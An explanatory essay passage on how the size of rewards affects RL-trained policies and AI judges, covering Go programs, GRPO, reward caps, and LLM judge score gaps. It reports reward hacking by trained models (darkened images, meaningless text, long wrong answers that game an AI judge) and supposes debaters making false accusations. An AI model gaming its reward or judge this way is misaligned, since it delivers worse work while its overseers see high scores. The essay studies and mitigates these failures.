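Kleine Buening and colleagues prove theorems about labelers who want to steer the policy, but they don't test whether real labelers do. To manipulate the outcome in the paper's examples, a labeler also needs a good idea of what the other labelers want and how the developer will combine the labels. A freelancer who judges chatbot answers for an hourly wage may know neither, and may not care how the model turns out. Volunteers on a platform such as Tournesol have a more obvious motive to manipulate the outcome, because they take part out of concern for the results.

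Whitfill and Slocum's five labelers were undergraduates and freelancers who earned about $15 an hour, plus bonuses for agreeing with one another. They agreed about 67% of the time on a small shared set of pairs. That percentage suggests that agreement meant choosing the same answer. If so, the bonus gave them no reason to state payments accurately. Exaggeration would also have been hard to spot in the training data, because no two labelers judged the same pair.

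A developer could test for exaggeration by giving several labelers the same pairs and telling a random half of the labelers that larger payments will have more influence on the model. If that half stated larger payments on all pairs, dividing each labeler's payments by their spread would mostly correct the exaggeration. If their payments rose mainly on the topics they cared about most, that would be good evidence of selective exaggeration, which division doesn't remove.

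## Policies trained on the size of the reward

A policy doesn't need to understand the rule that rewards it, whereas a labeler who exaggerates has to guess how the developer will combine the labels. Training samples many outputs and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely, so if padding an answer raises its reward, the policy will drift towards padded answers. How far it drifts depends partly on how much a larger reward counts. Developers of game-playing programs had to choose how much it should count before developers of chatbots did.

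### Go programs that gave up points

In the board game Go, two players place stones to surround territory, and the player with more points at the end wins. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, chose moves for their chance of winning and ignored the margin. *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) explains that all winning final positions were therefore equivalent to AlphaGo, and that it played weaker moves than it could have near the end of games. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) suggests that this is why AlphaGo played a move in the second game against Lee that commentators called "slack". The same paper examined how AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, played the board game Hex. In one nearly won position, AlphaZero valued every available move above 0.99, so it had almost no reason to prefer the quickest win. Similarly, a football team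 rated by win-only Elo has little reason to extend a 31–10 lead.

*SAI* (2019) measured how often this happens. Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, won all 200 games against a much weaker opponent. SAI, which the researchers had set to aim for high scores, won 194. Two strong amateurs then reviewed 20 wins by each program without knowing which was which. They found no suboptimal moves in 18 of SAI's wins and 11 of Leela Zero's.

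*SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) explains that using the score itself as the reward is risky. A program trained this way averages over possible outcomes, so a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a near-certain win by half a point. Suppose one move always wins by half a point, and another wins by 40 points half the time and loses by 20 otherwise. The second move has an average margin of 10 points, so a program that maximizes the average score will choose it.

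Pasqualini and colleagues trained a version of Leela Zero this way on a small board. It learned to play sensibly but lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur. In several balanced positions it played for a larger margin instead of a narrow win, and lost as a result. It also won only 15.5% of its games against one of the weaker versions of SAI, which had learned from wins and losses. This was a single training run, and the two programs differed in other ways, so the reward may not explain all of the weakness.

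KataGo, the program described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), adds a bounded reward for the score to the reward for winning. The bound limits how much risk a bigger margin can justify. If a win were worth 1, a loss −1 and the score between 0 and 0.1, no margin could justify lowering the chance of winning by more than five percentage points.

KataGo also learns from scores without being rewarded for them. Its neural network predicts the winner, the final score and the owner of each point on the board. If the program loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership prediction shows where the mistake was, not just that it lost. When Wu removed the score and ownership predictions, the program needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. Wins Above Bubble, a college basketball metric, also uses scores as evidence without rewarding them.

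### Dividing by the spread

Many developers now train language and image models with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt, the policy produces a group of answers, perhaps eight, and a reward model or an automatic check scores them. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

training signal = (answer's reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

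Training makes answers with a positive signal more likely and those with a negative signal less likely, in steps of limited size. The table shows the signals for several groups of four answers.

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Training signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.81, 0.81, 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.007 | −1.4, 0, 0, 1.4 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.21 | −1.4, 0, 0, 1.4 |
| 0.80, 0.81, 0.81, 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.04 | −0.7, −0.5, −0.5, 1.7 |
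| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | none |

The first two groups produce identical signals, although the gaps in the second are 30 times as large. A gap of 0.01 may be only noise in the reward model, but GRPO gives it the same weight as a gap of 0.3. A football rating that divided every margin by that week's typical margin would similarly count a three-point win in a week of close games as much as a rout in a week of routs.

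The division also limits the effect of outliers, as it did with Ana's inflated payments in the labeling example. If seven answers in a group of eight have equal rewards, the eighth gets a signal of 2.65 whether its reward is higher by 0.01 or by 1,000. The signal in GRPO therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps in a group, not on their overall scale.

### Win rates in place of scores

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes a failure in image generation to this division. The researchers trained an open image generator, FLUX.1-dev, to earn high scores from several reward models. With a reward model called UnifiedReward, the scores kept rising while the images grew unnaturally dark. With another, HPSv2, the colours became badly oversaturated and quality collapsed at around step 160. This is reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without doing the task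 better. Wang and colleagues argue that the reward models gave similar images nearly equal scores, and that GRPO then enlarged tiny differences and biases until they dominated training. HPSv2's scores were closer together than UnifiedReward's and its images deteriorated sooner, which fits the explanation.

To fix this, they had a different model compare every pair of images in the group. Each image's reward was its win rate, the share of comparisons it won. With eight images per prompt, this takes 28 comparisons, and it raised the time spent computing rewards from three seconds per step to seven.

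In an extra experiment, Wang and colleagues kept UnifiedReward but converted its scores into win rates, so only the form of the reward changed. The table gives the results on two tests of how well images match their prompts. Wang and colleagues built the first test themselves.

| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward's scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
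| The same scores as win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from the pairwise model | 69.46 | 70.53 |

On UniGenBench, the full method beat training on the scores by 5.84 points. Converting the scores to win rates accounts for only 0.70 of those points, and the rest came with the new pairwise model. The form of the reward still matters, because the conversion made the images drift much less towards the dark style.

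Win rates also may not stop the enlargement, because Pref-GRPO divides them by the group's spread too. If a tie counts as half a win, the rewards 0.80, 0.81, 0.81 and 0.82 become win rates of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the training signals are again −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Win rates change the signals when one answer is far ahead of the rest. In the third row of the GRPO table, the answer with a reward of 0.90 gets a signal of 1.7 from its score but would get 1.4 from its win rate. Converting scores to win rates may therefore have helped mainly by removing the extra credit for an unusually high score.

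### Ceilings and a sigmoid

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) directly studied limits on the reward in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. Most of their experiments used PPO, an older training method in which a second model, the critic, learns to predict rewards. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, and regularly measured how often an AI judge preferred its answers to the starting model's.

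When the reward had no cap, it kept rising while the win rate fell. The reward was then capped, so that any score above 5, for instance, counted as 5. Lower caps reduced the reward hacking, as did a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Their preferred method tapers the reward, and measures it relative to a reference answer that the starting model gives to the same prompt:

reward used in training = σ(score of new answer − score of reference answer)

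Here σ is the sigmoid, the same S-shaped function that the Bradley–Terry model uses. The result is the reward model's estimated probability that the new answer beats the reference answer. In Elo's terms, the reward is the policy's expected score against its earlier version. Going from level with the reference answer to one point ahead raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.73, but going from five points ahead to six adds only 0.004.

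The next table shows the results after one pass through the training data. The win rates are against the starting model and adjust for answer length.

| Reward used in PPO | Win rate | Length relative to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.10% | 2.2 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.00% | 3.4 |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 66.98% | 1.3 |
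| Sigmoid relative to reference answers | 70.81% | 1.3 |

A win rate of 0.10% means that training on the raw score ruined the model. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for slides about chip design in aerospace and gets a meaningless stream of technical and space-related words. In another, a user asks for a comparison of the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, and the policy describes the Caribbean at length without comparing prices.

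The fixed ceiling works like a hard cap in sport, and the sigmoid like Massey's conversion of a score into the probability that the winner is better. The failed clipping rule also sets a cap, but that cap rises with the running mean as the policy's scores rise. A basketball rating would have the same problem if it capped margins a little above the season's average, since teams could raise the cap by running up scores. Rescaling between the minimum and maximum also uses moving limits, but each extra point is worth less as the range widens, which may be why it worked.

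The sigmoid seems to discard little useful information, unlike a low cap in football. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's estimated probability roughly followed the judge's win rates up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points over the reference answer, and was a poor guide above that. Larger leads are about as uninformative as the late baskets in KenPom's study of rematches.

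The sigmoid mainly keeps the policy from getting worse later in training. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it does little to improve the best policy reached during training, so a developer who stopped at the right moment could do nearly as well without it. It also helped less under GRPO. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 on raw scores and ended near 0.62 with the sigmoid. With a Qwen model, raw scores did slightly better than the sigmoid.

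Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to GRPO having no critic that large rewards could destabilize. The division by the spread probably contributes too, because it undoes much of the taper. Suppose four answers score 5, 5.5, 5.5 and 6 points above the reference. The sigmoid squeezes their rewards into a range of 0.004, but GRPO stretches them back out to signals of −1.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.2. Without the sigmoid, the signals would be −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. A fixed ceiling still works after the division, because answers that all reach it get equal rewards and produce no signal.

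### Teaching a reward model that good answers are equal

A developer can also limit the reward earlier, when training the reward model. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) did this for generated video. Labelers marked each video as a pass or a fail on qualities such as physical plausibility. Pairing passes with fails gives ordinary Bradley–Terry comparisons, but these don't limit how far apart two passing videos can score. The reward model may give a few passing videos very high scores because of some irrelevant feature, which the policy will then learn to produce.

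Lian and colleagues therefore added pairs of passing videos, labelled as ties. The loss for a tie is

−½ log σ(gap) − ½ log σ(−gap)

which is lowest when the gap between the two scores is zero. They didn't tie failing videos together, since one failure can be much worse than another.

The ties barely changed the reward model's accuracy, from 77.63% to 78.27%, but they made the model better for training. Before training, a video generator scored 0.843 on a test of how realistic its human figures looked. Training against the plain reward model raised the score to 0.869. Training instead against the one with ties raised it to 0.900, about twice the improvement.

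This result is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' explanation of reward hacking. Ties bring the scores of good videos closer together, and the policy was trained with a form of GRPO, which divides by the spread of the scores. That division should have enlarged the remaining gaps even more, and it may have. But shrinking every gap by the same proportion would have left the training signals unchanged, and Lian and colleagues report smaller signals for the top-ranked videos. This suggests that the ties helped by removing isolated high scores. Converting scores to win rates has a similar effect.

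### What pass-or-fail rewards lose

In another experiment, Lian and colleagues added a second loss that trained the reward model to classify each video as a pass or a fail. Accuracy stayed almost the same, at 78.32% compared with 78.48%, but the average score gap between passes and fails shrank from 3.72 to 2.97. The video generator then scored lower on both tests, dropping from 0.900 to 0.883 for human figures and from 0.330 to 0.115 for quality of motion.

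Lian and colleagues conclude that a large gap is essential for good training. But GRPO cancels any uniform change in the size of the gaps, so a smaller gap can't be the whole explanation. Lian and colleagues also suggest that the classification loss blurred the finer differences between videos with the same label, which seems the more likely cause. Tied pairs also remove some of those differences, but only among passes and less completely.

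In mathematics, a program can check the final answer and give a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a lucky guess earns as much as a careful proof. If the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, GRPO gets no signal. *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of answers with no signal rose from about 40% to 69% as a 7-billion-parameter model trained. The model's accuracy on competition problems peaked at 46.3%, then fell to 43.0%.

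*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) restores some of the information that a pass-or-fail reward leaves out when training models to repair software. A set of tests decides whether each attempt passes. The policy then compares pairs of failed attempts at the same task, with access to the correct repair, and labels each preference slight, clear or strong. A Bradley–Terry model turns these comparisons into a bonus between −0.15 and +0.15, so a failed attempt can earn at most 0.15, while every passing attempt earns 1.

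This resembles using goal difference as a tie-breaker, because the bonus separates attempts with the same result but can't lift a failure above a pass. After 400 training steps, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with the bonus solved 34.7% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 32.1% for a model trained with test results alone. The gain is modest, since results varied by about one percentage point between evaluation runs, but average accuracy also rose with a larger model and on a second benchmark. Random bonuses in the same range did not produce the improvement.

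### What policies learn to exaggerate

People who worry about policies trained on the size of the reward may be concerned that the algorithm enlarges small gaps, that the policy learns features that raise its own score, or that it learns to make its rivals look worse. The evidence is much stronger for some of these concerns than for others.

GRPO enlarges small gaps because its formula divides by the spread of the rewards. Wu and colleagues describe an alternative that subtracts the average reward of the other answers and skips that division. In a group of four failed attempts with bonuses of −0.15, 0, 0 and 0.15, GRPO gives signals of −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, while the alternative gives −0.2, 0, 0 and 0.2. It is much less certain how much reward hacking the enlargement causes. The policies that Fu and colleagues trained with PPO also collapsed, although their version rescales signals across a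 whole batch and doesn't compare answers to the same prompt.

There is strong evidence that policies learn features that raise their own scores. The dark images and the nonsense about aerospace are examples. Tan and colleagues also recorded a collapse step by step. They replaced the check of the final answer with an AI judge that had a correct solution to refer to and scored the reasoning 0, 0.5 or 1. Accuracy rose normally to 44.0% over the first 300 steps. The answers then became much longer, because the judge gave long answers higher scores. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the average reward approached the maximum of 1.

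These researchers could repeat the training and change only the reward, whereas nobody can rerun a basketball season with a different rating. That makes the case for cause and effect much stronger than in the sports examples. The collapse also shows that a cap limits how much reward a policy can get but doesn't stop it from getting the maximum by gaming the judge. The judge's scores never exceeded 1, and the policy learned to get the full 1 with long, wrong answers.

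Tan and colleagues responded by counting the judge's scores only among correct answers. Their method, PAPO, adds two GRPO signals, one calculated from correctness across the whole group and the other from the quality of reasoning across the correct answers. A long, wrong answer gains nothing from a high score from the judge, and a group of entirely correct answers still produces a signal if their quality differs. PAPO reached 51.3% accuracy, while multiplying the two rewards before a single GRPO calculation reached 46.7%, barely better than checking answers alone.

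None of these experiments tests whether a policy learns to make rival answers look worse, and most give it no opportunity to do so. Under GRPO, an answer's rivals are answers that the same policy wrote separately. Under the sigmoid rule, the rival is a reference answer from a fixed model. A judge that reads two answers together does give the policy an opportunity, since an answer can warn that other answers are wrong.

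In debate training, two copies of a model argue for different answers, each replying to the other, and a judge picks a winner. Suppose each side's reward is the judge's confidence in its answer, and the two confidences add up to 100%. A debater that moves the judge from 60% to 70% gains the same reward whether it improved its own case or made a false accusation against its opponent. A researcher could train some debaters on the judge's confidence and others only on who won, give both groups the same opposing arguments, and count the false accusations. If the confidence-trained debaters made more of them, mainly when they were already ahead, they would be running up the score. Capping the reward at 80% confidence would remove the reason to keep attacking past that point, but a debater at 50% could still gain from a false accusation.

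## AI judges that score the gap between two answers

In the debate example, the debaters' rewards depend on the judge's confidence, so any error in that confidence becomes an error in the reward. An AI judge usually estimates the gap between two answers by scoring each one. It can pick the right winner and still get the gap badly wrong. Developers now train some judges with reinforcement learning, so the judges are rated too, and at least one team has rewarded its judge for reporting wide gaps.

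### A bonus for reporting a wide gap

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two small models in *JudgeLRM* to score each answer in a pair from 1 to 10. The reference scores came from GPT-4, so the models learned from gaps that an AI judge had estimated.

The judge earns 2 points for picking the right winner and loses 1.5 for picking the wrong one. It earns 1 more point for matching both reference scores exactly, or 0.6 if it picks the right winner and its two scores are off by a total of no more than 2. A "confidence" reward adds 0.2 if the winner is right and the reported gap is at least as large as the reference gap. The table shows the total when the reference scores are 8 and 5, leaving out a separate reward for correct formatting.

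| Reported scores | Total error | Reported gap | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 5 | 0 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 8 and 4 | 1 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 9 and 4 | 2 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 8 and 6 | 1 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 8 and 2 | 3 | 6 | 2.2 |
| 5 and 8 | 6 | 3, the wrong way | −1.5 |

Reporting 8 and 4 is just as inaccurate as reporting 8 and 6, but it earns 0.2 more. A judge that could predict the reference scores perfectly would earn the most by reporting them exactly, but one that can't will often earn more on average by exaggerating the gap. Suppose the first answer's reference score is certainly 8, but the second's is equally likely to be 4, 5 or 6. Reporting 8 and 5 earns 2.87 on average, while reporting 8 and 4 earns 2.93. In this example, reporting 4 instead of 5 earns more on average whenever a reference score of 4 is more than two-thirds as likely as a 5.

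The judge has an incentive to exaggerate the gap mildly, since it forfeits the 0.6 if its total error exceeds 2. But that limit applies only when the judge picks the right winner. If it picks the wrong one, it loses 1.5 whether it reports a gap of one point or nine, so it has no reason to report a narrow gap when it is unsure which answer won.

Once a judge reliably picks winners, the bonus can strongly affect what the judge learns, even though it is much smaller than the 3.5 points that depend on the winner. This is because Chen and colleagues trained with GRPO, which enlarges small differences in reward when the attempts in a group are otherwise alike.

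We don't know whether the trained judges exaggerated. Chen and colleagues tested a version without the confidence reward, but they also removed the reward for accurate scores, so we can't separate the effects of the two. Without both rewards, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 75.05 to 70.36 on a test with human labels. When they excluded tied pairs, it fell only from 83.47 to 82.44. The human labels also record only a win, a loss or a tie, so we can't use them to check whether the reported gaps were too wide.

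The paper gives a few examples of gaps instead of their distribution, and no later study appears to have measured them. In one example, GPT-4 scored two answers 8 and 4. The smaller judge gave them 8 and 4 in one output and 7 and 3 in another, matching GPT-4's four-point gap both times. In another example, the larger judge gave two sets of notes on American history 2 and 9, while a version of the same model trained to imitate GPT-4's judgments gave them 5 and 5. All three human annotators preferred the second set, so the larger judge picked the right winner, but nobody recorded how large the gap should have been.

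A fair test would train two otherwise identical judges, one with the 0.2 bonus and one without, and compare their gaps with the reference gaps on new pairs. One of the test sets that Chen and colleagues used already has 5,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4, which would supply the data. A developer who wants accurate gaps could also replace the bonus with one for gaps within a point of the reference gap, above or below.

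### Rewarding only the order

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges without any reference gap. Their main version names the better answer and earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A stricter version earns the 1 only if it is right whichever order the answers appear in, which discourages favouring the first answer. Two other versions give scores, one reading both answers together and the other reading each alone. Both earn the reward if the better answer gets the higher score, so scores of 8 and 7 earn the same reward as 10 and 0.

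This removes the direct reward for exaggerating the gap, but it doesn't reward accurate gaps either. A judge could double every gap without losing any reward, so Whitehouse and colleagues' training doesn't make the scores suitable for measuring how strong a preference is, though they say scores are useful for that.

Rewarding only the order can even widen the gaps of a judge that scores answers separately. Suppose each score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point. The better answer will come out ahead 76% of the time if its average score is one point higher, and 98% of the time if it is three points higher. Training therefore favours gaps that are wide compared with the random variation. Ties also earn nothing. On one test, an 8-billion-parameter model that scored answers separately gave equal scores to 25.1% of pairs before training and 9.4% after.

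Yet the judge that read both answers together reported larger gaps than the one that scored them separately. Both judges started from the same model and were trained with the same data and kind of reward, so the difference probably comes from the format. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that a judge distinguishes two answers more clearly when it can contrast them directly. But their data record only which answer was better, so we can't use them to check which judge's gaps were closer to the truth.

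### Gaps that are too wide and too narrow

Asjad (2026) gives the clearest measurement of an exaggerated gap, in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*. Decompilers turn a finished program back into source code, but the result is hard to read. Asjad had a language model rewrite this code with clearer names and comments. An AI judge and a human volunteer then rated 20 pairs of raw and rewritten code from 1 to 5.

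| Quality rated | Human: raw, rewritten | Human gap | Judge: raw, rewritten | Judge gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 2.05, 4.60 | 2.55 | 1.10, 4.65 | 3.55 |
| Structure | 3.65, 4.25 | 0.60 | 3.15, 4.50 | 1.35 |
| Comments | 1.45, 4.90 | 3.45 | 1.00, 4.85 | 3.85 |
| Overall usefulness | 3.00, 4.25 | 1.25 | 1.30, 4.75 | 3.45 |

The judge and the volunteer ranked the code similarly, with a correlation of 0.77 for overall usefulness, but the judge's overall gap was 2.8 times the volunteer's. About three-quarters of the difference came from the judge's much lower ratings of the raw code. For comments, the judge's gap was only 1.1 times the volunteer's, so a developer couldn't correct the exaggeration by dividing every gap by 2.8.

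This is weak evidence about AI judges in general. The only volunteer had no experience with decompiled code and, when shown four of the pairs again, gave the same rating only a quarter of the time. An expert might have agreed with the judge that the raw code was nearly useless. Asjad also points out that the judge and the rewriting model came from the same developer. The more secure finding is that two raters can agree well on a ranking while disagreeing badly about the gaps.

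Judges that score chatbot answers one at a time often have the opposite problem. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) gave 12 judges the preferred and rejected answers to 5,000 prompts, one answer at a time. Scores bunched near the top of the scale, and some judges gave even the rejected answers an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. Depending on the judge, 42.5 to 69% of pairs got equal scores on a five-point scale, and 23 to 48% on a ten-point scale.

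Each of these pairs had a preferred answer, but the judges' scores often failed to show it. A narrow gap isn't always an error, since both answers may be good. The scores also changed when a judge scored the same answer ten times. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70 to 80% of the time, so a one-point gap may be noise.

Girrbach and colleagues recovered some of the lost information by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of scoring 8 and a 40% chance of scoring 9, and gives another a 90% chance of 8 and a 10% chance of 9. The most likely score is 8 for both, but the averages are 8.4 and 8.1. Using these averages raised accuracy by up to five percentage points. Averaging breaks ties, but a gap of 0.3 still has no clear meaning.

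Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared GPT-5's scores as a judge with reference scores. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. When two answers to the same prompt were 10 points apart on the reference scale, GPT-5's scores were only about 1.8 points apart on average. Noise in the reference scores could account for part of this compression.

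The format of the task could explain why Asjad's judge exaggerated gaps while these judges compressed them. A judge that reads one answer has nothing to compare it with, and most fluent answers look good on their own. A judge that reads two answers together can use the scores to separate them, and may lower the worse one's score to make its choice clear. Asjad's judge apparently saw both versions of the code, since Asjad randomized their order. The two J1 judges support this explanation, because they differed mainly in format and the one that saw both answers scored them further apart.

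However, the material differed too. Raw decompiled code is plainly worse than a tidy rewrite, whereas Girrbach and colleagues used pairs of chatbot answers that may both have been decent. Asking Asjad's judge to rate each version separately would help show whether the format caused the exaggeration. If it did, the judge's average rating for the raw code should rise from 1.30 towards the volunteer's 3.00.

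Judges that score answers separately sometimes give extreme scores rather than bunching them near the top. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, asked two Gemini models to rate descriptions of a simulated spacecraft trying to land. The stronger model gave 274 of the 2,046 descriptions a 0 and 731 a 9. Scores like these can exaggerate the gap between some pairs and leave no gap between others. Extreme scores may suit this task better than chatbot answers, because a spacecraft that crashes has clearly failed.

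### Comparing two answers or scoring each alone

If single scores lose so much information, a developer may do better to ask the judge directly which answer is better. Landesberg tried both methods with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers, and Yu did so on the spacecraft descriptions. The table counts a tie as half right. Yu's single-score figures cover more pairs than the direct comparisons, but on the same pairs, comparing still did better by about eight and ten points.

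| Judge | Ties with single scores | Accuracy with single scores | Accuracy when comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Landesberg) | 59.8% | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Gemini Flash-Lite (Yu) | 47% | 57.1% | 65.2% |
| Gemini Flash (Yu) | 50% | 55.3% | 66.0% |

Most of GPT-5's improvement came from breaking ties. In 3,662 pairs, it gave both answers the same single score although their reference scores differed. When it compared the two answers directly, it chose the better one 78.5% of the time.

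Landesberg also measured how much a developer would gain by letting the judge choose between two answers, on a scale from 0% for a random choice to 100% for a perfect one. The judge reached 21.1% when it scored each answer separately and 61.2% when it compared them directly. In 500 of the 7,000 pairs, one answer was deliberately unhelpful, which made the task easier for both methods. Landesberg found that comparing didn't always help when the judge had to choose among four answers with a limited number of comparisons.

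The J1 results seem to point the other way. On a test with objectively correct answers, the 8-billion-parameter judge that compared answers was right in both orders for 39.1% of pairs, while the one that scored them separately was right for 53.8%. But the comparing judge is at a disadvantage on this measure because it has to be right twice. Random guesses would be right in both orders for only a quarter of pairs, while random separate scores would be right for about half.

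If we instead average the comparing judge's accuracy over the two orders and count the other judge's ties as half right, their accuracies are almost equal, at 58.8% and 58.5%. For the 70-billion-parameter judges, they are 72.6% and 71.9%. So the large advantage of comparing may apply mainly to judges not trained to avoid ties.

Arena runs Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. It has built an automatic evaluator, trained on millions of those votes, that also scores answers one at a time. The company says the evaluator predicts people's preferences 8 to 10% more accurately than leading AI judges such as GPT-5. Single scores can apparently work well when they come from a model trained on comparisons.

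A direct comparison normally leaves out the margin, but a developer can ask for it as a probability. Landesberg asked GPT-5 how likely one answer was to be better than the other, and its probabilities were off by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.27 for probabilities taken from the model's own word predictions. A stated probability is easy to check, unlike a three-point gap. If a judge gives a probability of 80% for each of 100 pairs, the answer it favours should be the better one in about 80 of them. But a probability, like the choices behind a Bradley–Terry score, doesn't measure how much the difference matters.

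### Arena-Hard and heavy losses

Some benchmarks rank models using the gap a judge sees between two answers. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) introduced Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena. An AI judge compares each model's answer with one from an older model, GPT-4-0314, and gives one of five verdicts: either answer is significantly or slightly better, or the two are about equal. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the verdicts into a win rate against GPT-4-0314.

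Heavy losses count for more than slight ones, which LMSYS found effective at separating models. Its announcement doesn't give the exact weight, so suppose each heavy win or loss counts three times. Suppose also that, against GPT-4-0314, Model X has 58 slight wins, 32 slight losses and 10 heavy losses, while Model Y has 52 slight wins and 48 slight losses.

| How verdicts count | Model X | Model Y |
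|---|---|---|
| Every verdict once | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Graded from 0 to 1 | 51.5% | 51.0% |
| Strong verdicts three times | 48.3% | 52.0% |

Model X wins more often than Model Y, but its ten heavy losses put it below Y when they count triple. Any weight above about 2.2 puts Y ahead. A developer may want this, since a model that is occasionally terrible can be worse than one that is often slightly disappointing. But the ranking then depends on a weight that somebody has to choose, just as a football rating depends on its cap.

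The middle row scores the five verdicts 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* puts the results for 72 models on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125, as averaging such scores over the two orders would give. On this scale, a strong verdict moves the result twice as far from a tie as a slight one, but that doesn't put Y ahead of X.

The extra weight also makes the ranking depend on how readily the judge gives its strongest verdict. LMSYS found that Claude 3 Opus was much less likely than GPT-4 Turbo to call an answer significantly better, and that it treated some serious mistakes in code and mathematics as minor. If a lenient judge picked the same winners but called seven of Model X's ten heavy losses slight, X's triple-weighted score would rise to 54.7% and X would pass Y again.

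Some of the actual scores fit this pattern. With Claude instead of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Yi-34B rose from 23.1% to 46.6% and one version of GPT-3.5 from 24.8% to 34.7%, as weak models would if they had fewer heavy losses. But the judges also disagreed about winners. One version of GPT-4 fell from 37.9% to 30.6%, and all three Claude models rose, possibly because Claude rates answers like its own more highly. GPT-4 Turbo's ranking was much closer than Claude's to people's votes on Chatbot Arena, which suggests that at least some of its low scores were justified.

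### Longer answers and narrower defeats

A developer could try to raise a model's Arena-Hard score by changing the length or style of its answers. LMSYS tested this by giving GPT-3.5 Turbo different instructions. The next table shows its win rate under each judge.

| Instruction | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Claude 3 Opus as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 28.0% |
| Be chatty | 23.9% | 28.5% |
| Explain with as much detail as possible | 29.9% | 40.8% |

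Asking for detail made the answers 28% longer and raised the score considerably under both judges. The chatty answers were 10 to 14% longer and scored about the same as the originals, so the judges weren't simply rewarding length. The detailed answers may have been more helpful, as LMSYS says. But the model was the same in every row, so a developer could gain several points on the benchmark by changing one instruction.

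Because heavy losses carry extra weight, weak models can raise their scores by losing less heavily. Suppose a model has 35 slight wins, 39 slight losses and 26 heavy losses. With triple weight on the heavy losses, its score is 23.0%. If more detail in its answers turned half of the heavy losses into slight ones, the score would rise to 27.8% with no extra wins. Oklahoma's Bob Stoops similarly tried to keep a defeat from looking too lopsided to poll voters.

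LMSYS's experiment doesn't show that this happened, because the published win rates don't separate heavy losses from slight ones. It also isn't evidence that any developer has padded answers to climb the ranking. LMSYS could find out how the detailed answers gained their points by comparing the verdicts on each prompt. If the extra weight mattered, many heavy losses should have become slight ones, in addition to any change in the number of wins.

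The benchmark's developers later added style control, which adjusts for features such as length and formatting, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Arena-Hard-Auto*. It isn't clear whether they also kept the original weight on strong verdicts. EvalScope, a separate testing tool, still offers an older version with the original 500 prompts and GPT-4-0314 as the opponent, and it does not support style control. A developer who reports a score from it can still benefit from a more detailed style.
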